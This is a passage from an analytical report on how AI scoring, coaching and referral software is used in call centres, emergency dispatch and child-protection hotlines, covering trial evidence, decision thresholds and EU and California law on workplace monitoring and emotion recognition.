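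Two features of the experiment limit what a contact centre can learn from it. The managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal, which the human resources department decided. Recruits might have reacted differently to feedback from a supervisor who also had that power. The experiment also defined success as collecting more from people in debt. The AI corrected insults and aggressive language, but the figures don't show whether debtors were treated better.

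### Recent evidence from the workplace

Fouarge and colleagues studied what happened when the European company replaced its three-call method. From 2023, the trainers received an analysis of all their handlers' calls, with labels for the topic, the handler's communication style and the time spent talking, silent or on hold. Handlers had no direct access to the data, and the trainers decided what to share in coaching sessions, which took place every two weeks on average. Unlike the managers in Luo and colleagues' third experiment, who passed on an AI's feedback, these trainers chose the content as well as the delivery.

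The company introduced the analysis in two teams in May and two more in July, while a fifth team carried on as before. The researchers compared nearly 188,000 calls by 147 handlers across the teams. Average call time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9 per cent. Roughly half of the reduction came from less talking and most of the rest from less time on hold.

Newer handlers improved most. Those with less than about four months at the company cut their call times by 17 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the others, and made their largest gains on topics they had found difficult. Longer-serving handlers mainly became more concise, using fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe". If novices dislike feedback from an AI, as Tong and colleagues found, it may be better to have a trainer use the AI's analysis than to do without it.

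The company changed whole teams at a time, and each team had its own trainer, so the comparison depends on five trainers and is less secure than the number of calls suggests. If a couple of them happened to get better that summer, the gains would look like an effect of the AI. The team that carried on as before also included all the most experienced handlers. The researchers allowed for length of service and tried several other comparison groups, and got similar results, which makes a large error less likely.

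Shorter calls are not necessarily better. A stated aim of the company's training was to bring average call time below 600 seconds, and the Kaiser nurses' complaints show the harm such a target can do. At this company, customer satisfaction rose by about 5 per cent, though customers rated only 7 per cent of calls and the rise could be due to chance. The largest savings were in the longest calls, where handlers had probably been struggling to find an answer, so losing that time is unlikely to have bothered many customers.

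The system in this study attached fixed labels to calls and couldn't write advice. There appears to be no published field trial of a language model that coaches call handlers, so the best evidence comes from similar kinds of work. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people practised responding to someone with a problem, and some received personal feedback from a language model. Participants counted as improved only if the change was too large to be measurement error. Of those who received personal feedback, 21.6 per cent improved, against 9.0 per cent of those who watched a training video and 2.9 per cent of those who got neither. Among those who got both, 26.3 per cent improved. The feedback clearly worked better than the video, but most people showed no reliable improvement with either.

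*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) tested more than 90 novice counsellors who practised with simulated clients. Those who also received AI feedback ended up 0.72 standard deviations more empathetic than those who only practised, a considerable difference. However, the feedback group's empathy rose by only about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance, so part of the gap probably came from a decline among those who practised without feedback. This suggests that a contact centre that gives staff a simulator without feedback may not make them more empathetic, and could make them less so. Neither experiment followed people into months of real calls, and a handler with a queue of angry customers has less time to be empathetic than a volunteer has.

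AI can also give handlers suggestions during a conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers and found that such an assistant raised productivity by about 15 per cent, mostly by helping novices. AI Native Landscape puts the gain for novices at 34 per cent and points out that the assistant was much less capable than current ones. Fouarge and colleagues note that the assistant slightly harmed the performance of the most able workers who followed its suggestions.

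A handler may copy a suggestion that improves the current call without learning anything, so such a suggestion isn't necessarily coaching. A large technology firm has randomly given some of its sales and support staff AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls. The trial's registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, lists subsequent learning among the outcomes, which is the right way to assess coaching.

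### When people would rather have no human watching

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments, with 3,499 participants in total, in which people accepted tracking more readily when only an algorithm would see the data than when a person would analyse it. This contrasts with the evidence above, which might suggest that workers want a person involved.

In one experiment, 117 students chose which of two versions of an app would track them during a test. Both collected the same data and supposedly improved results equally, but an analyst operated one of them. About 79 per cent chose the version with no analyst. In another, 215 business students considered two job offers from companies that tracked employees' social interactions with electronic badges. They were more likely to accept the offer in which an algorithm ran the badges (3.5 on a seven-point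 scale) than the one in which a person did (2.7). With the algorithm, they expected to worry less about what others thought of them and to feel freer.

Both figures are below the midpoint of the scale, so the students disliked the algorithm too, though less than the alternative. When the researchers repeated the experiment and added an employer that didn't track anyone, participants preferred it to the other two.

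Schlund and Zitek got a different result. In their first experiment, 107 people recalled one time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI (2.8 on a seven-point scale) than under the person (3.3).

The two sets of findings are consistent if people mainly fear embarrassment from a human observer and mistakes from software. A handler who gets private advice from software about interrupting can ignore it if it's wrong, and nobody has to listen to her worst moments. If the same finding affects her bonus, a mistake matters more to her than embarrassment, and she may want a person who can take the circumstances into account. Schlund and Zitek's experiment on telephone sales supports this, because people minded an algorithm more than a human observer only when the purpose was to evaluate them.

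But purpose can't be the whole explanation. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed adults about tracking badges that would serve either their personal development or their employer's personnel decisions. People were more willing to accept tracking for development, but they still preferred the algorithm to a person when the data would feed into personnel decisions (2.9 against 2.6).

The experiments also gave the person different roles. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, technology always collected the data and the person was an extra observer, whereas in Schlund and Zitek's the person replaced the AI. People can easily dislike an extra observer who can only judge them. None of these experiments offered participants a person who could correct the software's mistakes, which workers in the UK study of telecoms and finance call centres valued. A centre that adds a human reviewer should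 therefore make sure the reviewer can help the handler, who may otherwise experience the review as more surveillance.

### A prompt, a flag or a training module

A centre that detects frequent interruptions can, for example, show the handler a private prompt, alert her supervisor, or have the software automatically assign her a training module. These responses have different consequences, even if the software analyses the calls in the same way.

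| | Private prompt | Flag to the supervisor | Assigned module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the problem | Only the handler | The supervisor, and the handler if the supervisor raises it | The handler and anyone who can see training records |
| Who can dismiss it | The handler | The supervisor | Nobody, unless the employer gives someone the right |
| If the software is wrong | A brief distraction | A few minutes of checking, or an unneeded session if the supervisor doesn't check | Wasted time and a misleading record |
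| If the software is right but somebody ignores it | The habit continues and nobody else knows | The supervisor answers for it | The record shows an unfinished module |

If the software mistakes a delay on the line for interruptions, a private prompt goes to the person best placed to recognise the error, the handler, who was on the call and remembers that the line was bad. But she is a poor judge of some real faults. People often don't notice that they interrupt, so she may dismiss prompts that customers would agree with. Private prompts work best for habits that do little harm and that the handler wants to change.

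The prompt also has to stay private. If the employer stores a count of prompts that a supervisor can look up in March, the prompts of January and February were flags all along. Handlers who suspect this will treat them as flags from the start. (Whether the law treats them differently is another question.)

A flag takes more of the supervisor's time but can lead to a better diagnosis. The supervisor can listen for the delay, ask about the pressure to keep calls short, and decide to do nothing. If the supervisor accepts a wrong flag without listening, the handler gets advice for a problem she doesn't have, and perhaps a note on her file. The note can do more damage than the session if the centre also gives it to its scoring software, since Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that such notes can change the software's assessment of a call.

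An assigned module is the only one of the three that software handles entirely, from recording the call to putting training in the handler's calendar. It is harmless for most people. Suppose 10 of a centre's 100 handlers habitually interrupt customers, and the software flags eight of them and nine of the other 90. The centre assigns 17 half-hour modules, and the nine handlers who didn't need one lose four and a half hours between them. If a supervisor first listened to three calls of 11.5 minutes for each of the 17, the checks would take nearly ten hours, so the time saved would not by itself justify human review.

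The case for review depends on whether the module does more than teach. If it only teaches, the employer can skip the supervisor and let handlers decline it with one click. If an unfinished module leads to a warning, or a completed one counts against a handler who applies for promotion, assigning the module is also a personnel decision, and checking it is worth ten hours. Short clips of the supposed interruptions would reduce the work to perhaps an hour or two.

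A centre can also combine these arrangements. It could start with private prompts and alert a supervisor only if customers complain or the handler asks for help. It should count how often handlers dismiss each type of prompt, without recording who did so. If most handlers dismiss prompts about interrupting but accept prompts about forgotten address checks, somebody should listen to a few of the flagged interruptions before the centre uses that measure for anything else.

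## Referring a caller or case to another service

A supervisor can usually correct a coaching mistake the following week, but a centre may have only minutes to decide on a referral. An unnecessary referral and a missed one are also seldom equally bad. A customer loses a quarter of an hour if a bank needlessly passes them to its hardship team, but someone who can no longer pay the mortgage may lose their home if the bank fails to refer them. A QA team can reasonably try to get as many scores right as possible, but a centre that refers callers has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

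### How likely the need has to be

Suppose a caller needs another service with probability *p*. A needless referral costs *C_false*, a missed one costs *C_missed*, and a correct decision costs nothing extra. Referring then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, and not referring has an expected cost of *p* × *C_missed*. Referring is the better choice when:

*p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)*

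If missing a needed referral is 19 times as bad as making a needless one, the threshold for referral is a 5 per cent chance that the caller needs help. Referring 20 callers exactly at that threshold would reach one person who needs help and trouble 19 who don't. A centre that follows this rule will therefore knowingly make many needless referrals, so low precision alone does not show that something has gone wrong.

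The costs of mistakes can matter as much as the software. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, suppose the firm acted on every flag without review. If a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case cost 19, its mistakes would cost 669 at the high threshold, 685 at the middle one and 1,245 at the low one. If a missed case cost 100, the totals would be 3,099, 1,495 and 1,488, and the low threshold would be narrowly the best.

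The rule works only if the software's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 callers given a 5 per cent probability need a referral. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of which developed new models. None of the 11 reported checking calibration. The rule also assumes that the receiving service has room. If a hardship team can take 20 people a day and 60 pass the threshold, a needless referral may displace someone who needs help, so the centre must also rank callers.

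Whoever sets the threshold in the software also decides how to weigh missed referrals against unnecessary ones, even if nobody has discussed it. The person accountable for the service, such as an ambulance service's medical director, should make this decision rather than a vendor's engineer, and should first consult the staff who receive the referrals and people in the callers' position. Many firms haven't settled this. In a survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers at UK financial firms, a third did not know who should be accountable for what AI does to vulnerable customers (Jones, 2026, *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*).

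An organisation that considers only its own costs will set the wrong threshold for referral. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the choice at a child-abuse hotline, where a needless investigation burdens a family and a missed case can end in a child's death. The agency's budget reflects little of either harm.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

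An emergency dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listens to emergency medical calls in Copenhagen and, every second, estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest.

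| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly not treated as arrests | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software found more of the arrests but raised between four and five false alarms for each real one.

In the trial, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher saw each alert. Dispatchers who saw one could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The researchers compared results for the 654 calls in which a registry confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw the alerts and 90.5 per cent when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the alerts made no clear difference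 to how often they gave instructions for chest compressions.

The software was good at detecting arrests, but its alerts changed little, partly because dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests in the trial. The trial included only calls on which the software had raised an alert, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of those arrests unaided. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but the largest possible improvement was 9.5. By a rough calculation from their figures, the alerts could have raised recognition by up to about seven points, so the trial doesn't show that they were useless.

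The other reason is that dispatchers often didn't act on the alerts. In the group that saw the alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests that the software had detected. The alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised an arrest, but did not make them faster. Their hesitation is understandable when four in five alerts are false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no reasons for its predictions, so a dispatcher could check an alert only by continuing to question the caller. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

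They also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. Across both groups, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response (a 2.7 per cent increase), or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. Under the cost rule, obeying every alert would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly. Most people would probably say that it is, unless another patient needs the ambulance. However, recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and the trial did not test survival.

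### Later trials and a deployment in Seattle

Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations in Sweden in which several patients were waiting for a non-urgent ambulance. In about half of these situations, software showed the dispatcher which patient it rated at highest risk. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs taken later, 68.3 per cent of the time with the software and 62.5 per cent without it. Random choice would have sent it to the sickest patient 55.7 per cent of the time.

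Dispatchers followed the recommendation in 80.9 per cent of cases, and the researchers estimate that always following it would have raised the result to 72.2 per cent. Dispatchers may have followed it so often partly because it couldn't be a false alarm like those in Copenhagen, since an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The software also showed whether its confidence was high or low. Dispatchers followed both kinds of recommendation about equally often, although high-confidence recommendations were right 78.5 per cent of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4 per cent.

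The benefit is less certain than it appears from these figures. Spangler and colleagues had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they warn that repeating the estimation with different random numbers could make the result statistically non-significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison when the software showed no recommendation.

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a planned Canadian study of software that will show call-takers how likely a cardiac arrest is and why. For example, it might point to a caller's remark that the patient is "making strange sounds", since gasping can be mistaken for normal breathing. Emergency centres will alternate between periods with and without the software, and the researchers will measure both recognition of arrests and patient survival.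 No group will see the alerts without the reasons, so the study can't show how much the reasons contribute.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that, since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has prompted Seattle dispatchers during live calls to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The fire department says that the dispatcher has "ultimate authority" and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The number of calls sent to the nurse line still rose by 32 per cent. Other changes may have contributed, but an increase of that size suggests that prompts can have a large effect even when people are free to ignore them.

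The rise doesn't show whether callers are better off, and the department has no figures on how the AI affects their outcomes. In Seattle, a mistaken referral can be harmful because callers sent to the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance if they turn out to need one. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retired woman waited more than ten hours after such a transfer and was later found dead. Her estate is suing.

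If wrongly diverting a patient is 19 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, a dispatcher should divert a caller only when the chance that the caller needs an ambulance is below 5 per cent. The prompts the department describes suggest diversion. A warning when a dispatcher is about to divert someone who may be seriously ill would address the more dangerous mistake of wrongly diverting a patient.

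### Which families to investigate

Staff at child-protection hotlines usually have more time than ambulance dispatchers, but they can't send an investigator to every family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm introduced in 2016 uses administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be reported again. Staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate.

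A technical fault later caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Staff compensated less clearly for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

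This is encouraging evidence against automation bias, but it doesn't prove that staff noticed the errors. Someone who hears an alarming account and finds a long history in the records may investigate whatever the score. Staff could do this because they still had the call and the full records, and had learned to make decisions before the algorithm was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones.

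Staff did take the algorithm into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have counted as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of such cases, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45 per cent.

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues reported that staff in the same county had reduced a racial disparity that the algorithm alone would have produced. The county then supplied corrected data, and the team repeated the analysis. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives both sets of results.

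| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff with the algorithm, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the algorithm, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the algorithm, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

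The main finding held after the correction, but the last row shows that staff had almost the same gap before the algorithm arrived, so they mostly kept the algorithm from widening the disparity. The "algorithm alone" is a hypothetical rule that every child with a high score is investigated. It would cover 58 per cent of all the children, more than staff investigated, which may account for some of the difference.

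The corrected data do not support the original finding on accuracy. The algorithm alone was right more often than staff using it in the original data (51.0 per cent against 46.5), but slightly less often in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because whether a child enters foster care depends partly on whether anyone investigates.

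*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided some of these difficulties by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county and using hospital records to measure harm. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted foster care from past records.

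When the score was available, children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met the standard. The teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of those with high scores, but they chose better within each group. In their notes, they more often mentioned who had custody, what other children lived in the home and what had recently changed. The benefit came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those in which the notes showed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

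The law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Social workers who had the score still appeared to do slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped social workers, but weaker evidence that they did better than the algorithm would have alone.

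### Information the software lacks

The emergency trials and the child-protection studies seem to conflict. Dispatchers in Copenhagen and Sweden would have identified more of the right patients if they had followed the software more often. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no sign that following the score more closely would have helped.

The most likely explanation is that people in these studies differed in what information they could add. In Copenhagen, the software analysed the same conversation the dispatcher heard. The Swedish software used the nurses' own notes and answers. In Colorado, the score came from past records and left out the current allegation, which the social workers could see. They also had a group discussion, whereas a dispatcher has a minute or two. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task.

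In the child-protection studies, staff used the scores but did not simply obey them. Staff in Allegheny County investigated more of the highest-scoring cases after the algorithm was introduced, but staff in Colorado did not. This may be because Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, whereas consulting the score in Colorado was voluntary.

The studies also differ on race. The overall racial gap barely changed in Allegheny. In Colorado, social workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, but this gap largely disappeared when social workers had the score. The Colorado sample included only 170 Black children, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

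### Callers in difficulty and suspected fraud

Commercial and public contact centres have begun to flag callers who may need special help, but there appears to be no comparable trial of these systems. The Australian government agency Services Australia launched such a system in March 2026. The OECD's *AI for responsive social services* (2026) describes how the system uses machine learning, language models and human oversight to find signs of vulnerability in customers' complaints, including indirect ones. Early results suggest that it speeds up support and improves the allocation of complex cases, but they don't establish how many vulnerable people it misses. "Human oversight" is also a vaguer description than Seattle's, because it could mean that a person approves each referral or only that somebody checks a sample later.

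Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, also in Australia, has been building software to recognise signs of financial hardship during a live call and show them to contact-centre staff, according to iTnews' *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank is finding hardship in customer calls with AI*. The call handler could then make the referral. A flag during the call has a large advantage over one raised afterwards, because the handler can ask the customer a question such as "Are you worried about the next payment?" and may learn within ten seconds whether the flag is right.

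Software that analyses only the conversation may add little for a handler who is already listening carefully, as in Copenhagen, though it could still help a new or tired one. Software that also shows the handler two missed payments and an earlier call about the same bill adds information that isn't in the conversation, which is closer to the arrangement in Colorado.

Bassett's *Top tips for supporting vulnerable customers* lists phrases that monitoring software can search for, including "eviction notice", "domestic violence" and "confused". A caller who says "I'm confused" may have dementia or may just have received a badly written letter. The centre might refer the caller to a specialist team, give them contact details for an outside organisation or remove them from the debt collection process. It should set a separate threshold for each response. Even a small chance of hardship justifies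 offering a charity's phone number, but a firm may reasonably want to know more before it stops collecting a debt.

Suspected fraud calls for even more care, because the caller may be the victim or the suspect. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls involve fraud, and software catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. About 118 calls are flagged, and 15 per cent of those flags are correct. If a 5 per cent chance of fraud is enough to justify an extra security question, every flagged caller should get one. But if reporting an innocent customer to investigators is four times as bad as failing to report a guilty one, a report requires at least an 80 per cent chance of guilt. The probability from the flag alone is far below that, so somebody first needs to corroborate it by checking the account records and listening to the call.

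Westpac NZ (2026) surveyed 529 people and found that 49 per cent were comfortable with their bank using AI to detect and prevent fraud, while 26 per cent were uncomfortable. This doesn't settle who should act on a flag, because some of the people who were comfortable might object if a flag froze their own account before anyone had looked at it.

### When software could refer on its own

Having a person check referrals first prevents needless ones but takes time, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than the check prevents. Suppose again that we assign a loss of 1 to a needless referral and 19 to a missed one. Suppose also that a check carries a loss of 0.2 and, optimistically, is always right. The best arrangement then depends on how much the delay harms someone who really needs help.

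| Harm from waiting for the check | A person should check when the probability of need is | Software should refer on its own above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% to 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.2% to 27% | 27% |
| 15 | Never | 5% |

If missing a case does 19 units of harm and waiting for a reviewer does 15, even a perfect reviewer is not worth waiting for. Real reviewers make mistakes, which strengthens the argument for automatic referral.

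Cardiac arrest comes closest to this situation. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute says the chance of survival drops by about 10 per cent for every minute without chest compressions. EU law classes emergency services' triage software as high-risk. These services already automate some of the response. The European Emergency Number Association's *From manual routines to life-saving automation* describes a service that automatically dispatches most of its highest-priority ambulances as soon as a person has assessed the call. It also alerts nearby volunteers automatically.

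People can be inconsistent in making referrals. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in Denmark's Capital Region alerted volunteers in only 57 per cent of eligible cases. If the rule for alerting volunteers is clear, there is little reason to rely on dispatchers to remember it.

A service could go further and let the software send an ambulance as soon as it raises an alert, before the dispatcher has recognised a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher could cancel the ambulance after a few more questions. In Copenhagen, this could have brought a full response to the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and saved some time on the others. The dispatcher would still have to recognise the arrest to coach the caller in chest compressions. The false alarms would also have to do little harm, and volunteers may stop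 responding if four out of five alerts are false.

Few decisions in an ordinary contact centre meet both conditions. A temporary hold on a suspicious transfer may meet them, because the money can disappear within minutes and an honest customer can release the payment after a quick check. Closing the account does not meet both. Even a text message with a helpline number can be dangerous if the caller has mentioned domestic violence and the abuser reads the caller's messages. A call handler can ask whether it is safe to send one.

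Automatic referral should also add to what people can do rather than replace it. The Copenhagen software missed 15 per cent of cardiac arrests, and for technical reasons it failed to process about a quarter of calls during the trial. Lee and colleagues cite a later study of its errors, which found that missed arrests often involved language barriers or callers who said the patient was breathing normally. A dispatcher who hears something worrying should therefore act on it even if no alert appears.

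The same applies where an AI answers the phone and decides whether a caller reaches a person. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025), Warwick Law in the Community asked 14 English councils about their systems. Worcestershire's chatbot passes callers to a human operator if they ask. Birmingham, which receives about 2.5 million calls a year, did not clarify when its system would transfer a resident with complex needs. People who can't explain their problem to a chatbot may also not know they can ask for a person. A council could automatically transfer callers after the chatbot fails to understand them twice, and each unnecessary transfer would take only a few minutes of a call handler's time.

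## What the law accepts as a human decision

When a supervisor confirms a flag about a missed disclosure and gives the call handler a written warning, the employer will usually say that the supervisor made the decision, but the law doesn't always accept this. It may limit how heavily the supervisor can rely on the software, or require her to check the flag in a particular way. Some rules also apply to the monitoring itself, whoever makes the decision afterwards.

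### Rules that apply whoever decides

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows employers to use AI systems it classes as "high-risk" only under certain conditions. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must meet standards of accuracy and documentation, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it. Point 4(b) of Annex III places several workplace uses in this class, including AI that makes decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.

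The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this provision to mean that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, which a reviewer doesn't change, so a vendor can't make scoring software low-risk by adding an approval button.

The Commission also considers monitoring or evaluation enough to make a system high-risk, even if it affects no contractual term such as pay or working time. The Act's wording is "monitor and evaluate", so an employer could argue that a system has to do both, but scoring software does both. Performance includes the quality of someone's work, and behaviour includes responsiveness to clients. On this reading, automated QA that scores named call handlers is high-risk even if the employer uses the scores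 only for coaching.

The Act exempts some systems that do minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The Commission's examples include software that compiles attendance records that employees entered themselves and sends them to managers without scoring or flagging anyone. Call-scoring software will rarely qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and under EU law profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's performance at work. A vendor can't gain the exemption by selling transcription, scoring and ranking as separate modules, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

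An employer has a better chance of staying outside the high-risk class if it never sees the system's results. The Commission would exclude a system that supports workers in their tasks if it isn't designed to press them for more output and flags problems only to the worker. A private prompt that tells a handler she interrupts customers could meet this test, but it fails if her supervisor can see a count of the prompts.

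The Commission treats training similarly. It does not class an AI system as high-risk if the system marks quizzes in a voluntary module and gives feedback only to the employee. It does if the system's assessment of training feeds into appraisals, promotion or the handler's chances of keeping the job. But software that assigns a module based on its monitoring of the handler's calls is probably high-risk however the quiz results are used, because it is already monitoring performance.

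An exception also applies to AI that an employer uses only to meet outside legal obligations, such as logging transactions under financial rules. Many contact centres could describe their monitoring as compliance work, but they lose the exception if they also use the results to assess staff, for example by using the same scores for sales coaching.

Point 5(d) separately covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts would be high-risk under this point, even though dispatchers are free to ignore every alert. A system like Nashville's, which assesses call-takers' performance, fits more naturally under point 4(b).

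Under the Act, an employer also takes on the provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose. An EU firm that set up an OpenAI model to score its own call handlers would probably take on these duties, and so have to do much more than a firm that bought a finished product.

The Commission's reading could still change. The general chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft in mid-November.

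The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the date when the obligations apply to workplace systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had appeared.

Even after that date, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.) A private contact centre that buys scoring software in 2026 might therefore stay outside the rules for years. Vendors often replace the language model in their products, and it is unclear whether a new model that applies the same scorecard would count as a significant change. Until a court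 or regulator settles this, workers at two centres with nearly identical software could have different protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires employers to have a legal basis for analysing calls, to tell people about the analysis and to assess serious risks beforehand. UK law has similar requirements. Legal 500 notes that employers in Germany must also consider whether the works council, which represents staff, has a right to co-determine the use of AI that can monitor performance.

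### Inferring emotions

Human review does not make a banned use of AI lawful. The EU has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act* page), except for medical or safety reasons (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

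The ban covers only inference from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face, because that is how the Act defines emotion recognition. It applies to software that infers a handler's irritation from pitch and loudness. In separate guidelines on prohibited practices in 2025, the Commission explained that the ban generally doesn't cover software that looks for irritated wording in a transcript. An employer could therefore switch from voice analysis to transcript analysis and keep giving handlers a score called "sentiment".

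In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers it illegal for a call centre to track its employees' anger through their voices, but it doesn't apply the ban to tracking customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers. Rating handlers by how their customers sound might therefore fall outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk evaluation of staff.

Data protection law can stop the analysis of customers' emotions as well. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €670,000, over software that analysed recorded customer service calls for signs of emotion and ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied. Employees then chose whom to call back. The bank also used the analysis to assess the quality of its employees' work.

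A person therefore made the final choice, but the authority still ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank hadn't told customers about the analysis or given them a workable way to object. It had recognised in its own risk assessment that the processing was high-risk, but offered no real remedies. The decision came before the AI Act and rests on the GDPR, so it remains relevant to centres that believe they are safe because they analyse only the customer's side of a call.

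California's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1883 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026) bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". The act doesn't require the inference to come from biometric data, so it probably covers sentiment analysis of a handler's transcribed words, which the EU ban generally leaves out. Because the act refers to an "individual" rather than an employee, a worker could argue that it also covers customers' emotions inferred from a recording of the worker's call. The employer would reply that it was using the tool on the customer.

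AB 1883 doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the scope of this exception is an important open question. A tool that detects when a lorry driver is tired would clearly qualify. A contact centre might also claim the exception for monitoring its staff's voices for stress, but its case would be much weaker if supervisors could see the results in a performance dashboard.

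Two law firms writing in the National Law Review disagree about whether the act gives employees a private right of action, meaning the right to bring their own lawsuits. One (2026) says it does, and the other says it doesn't.

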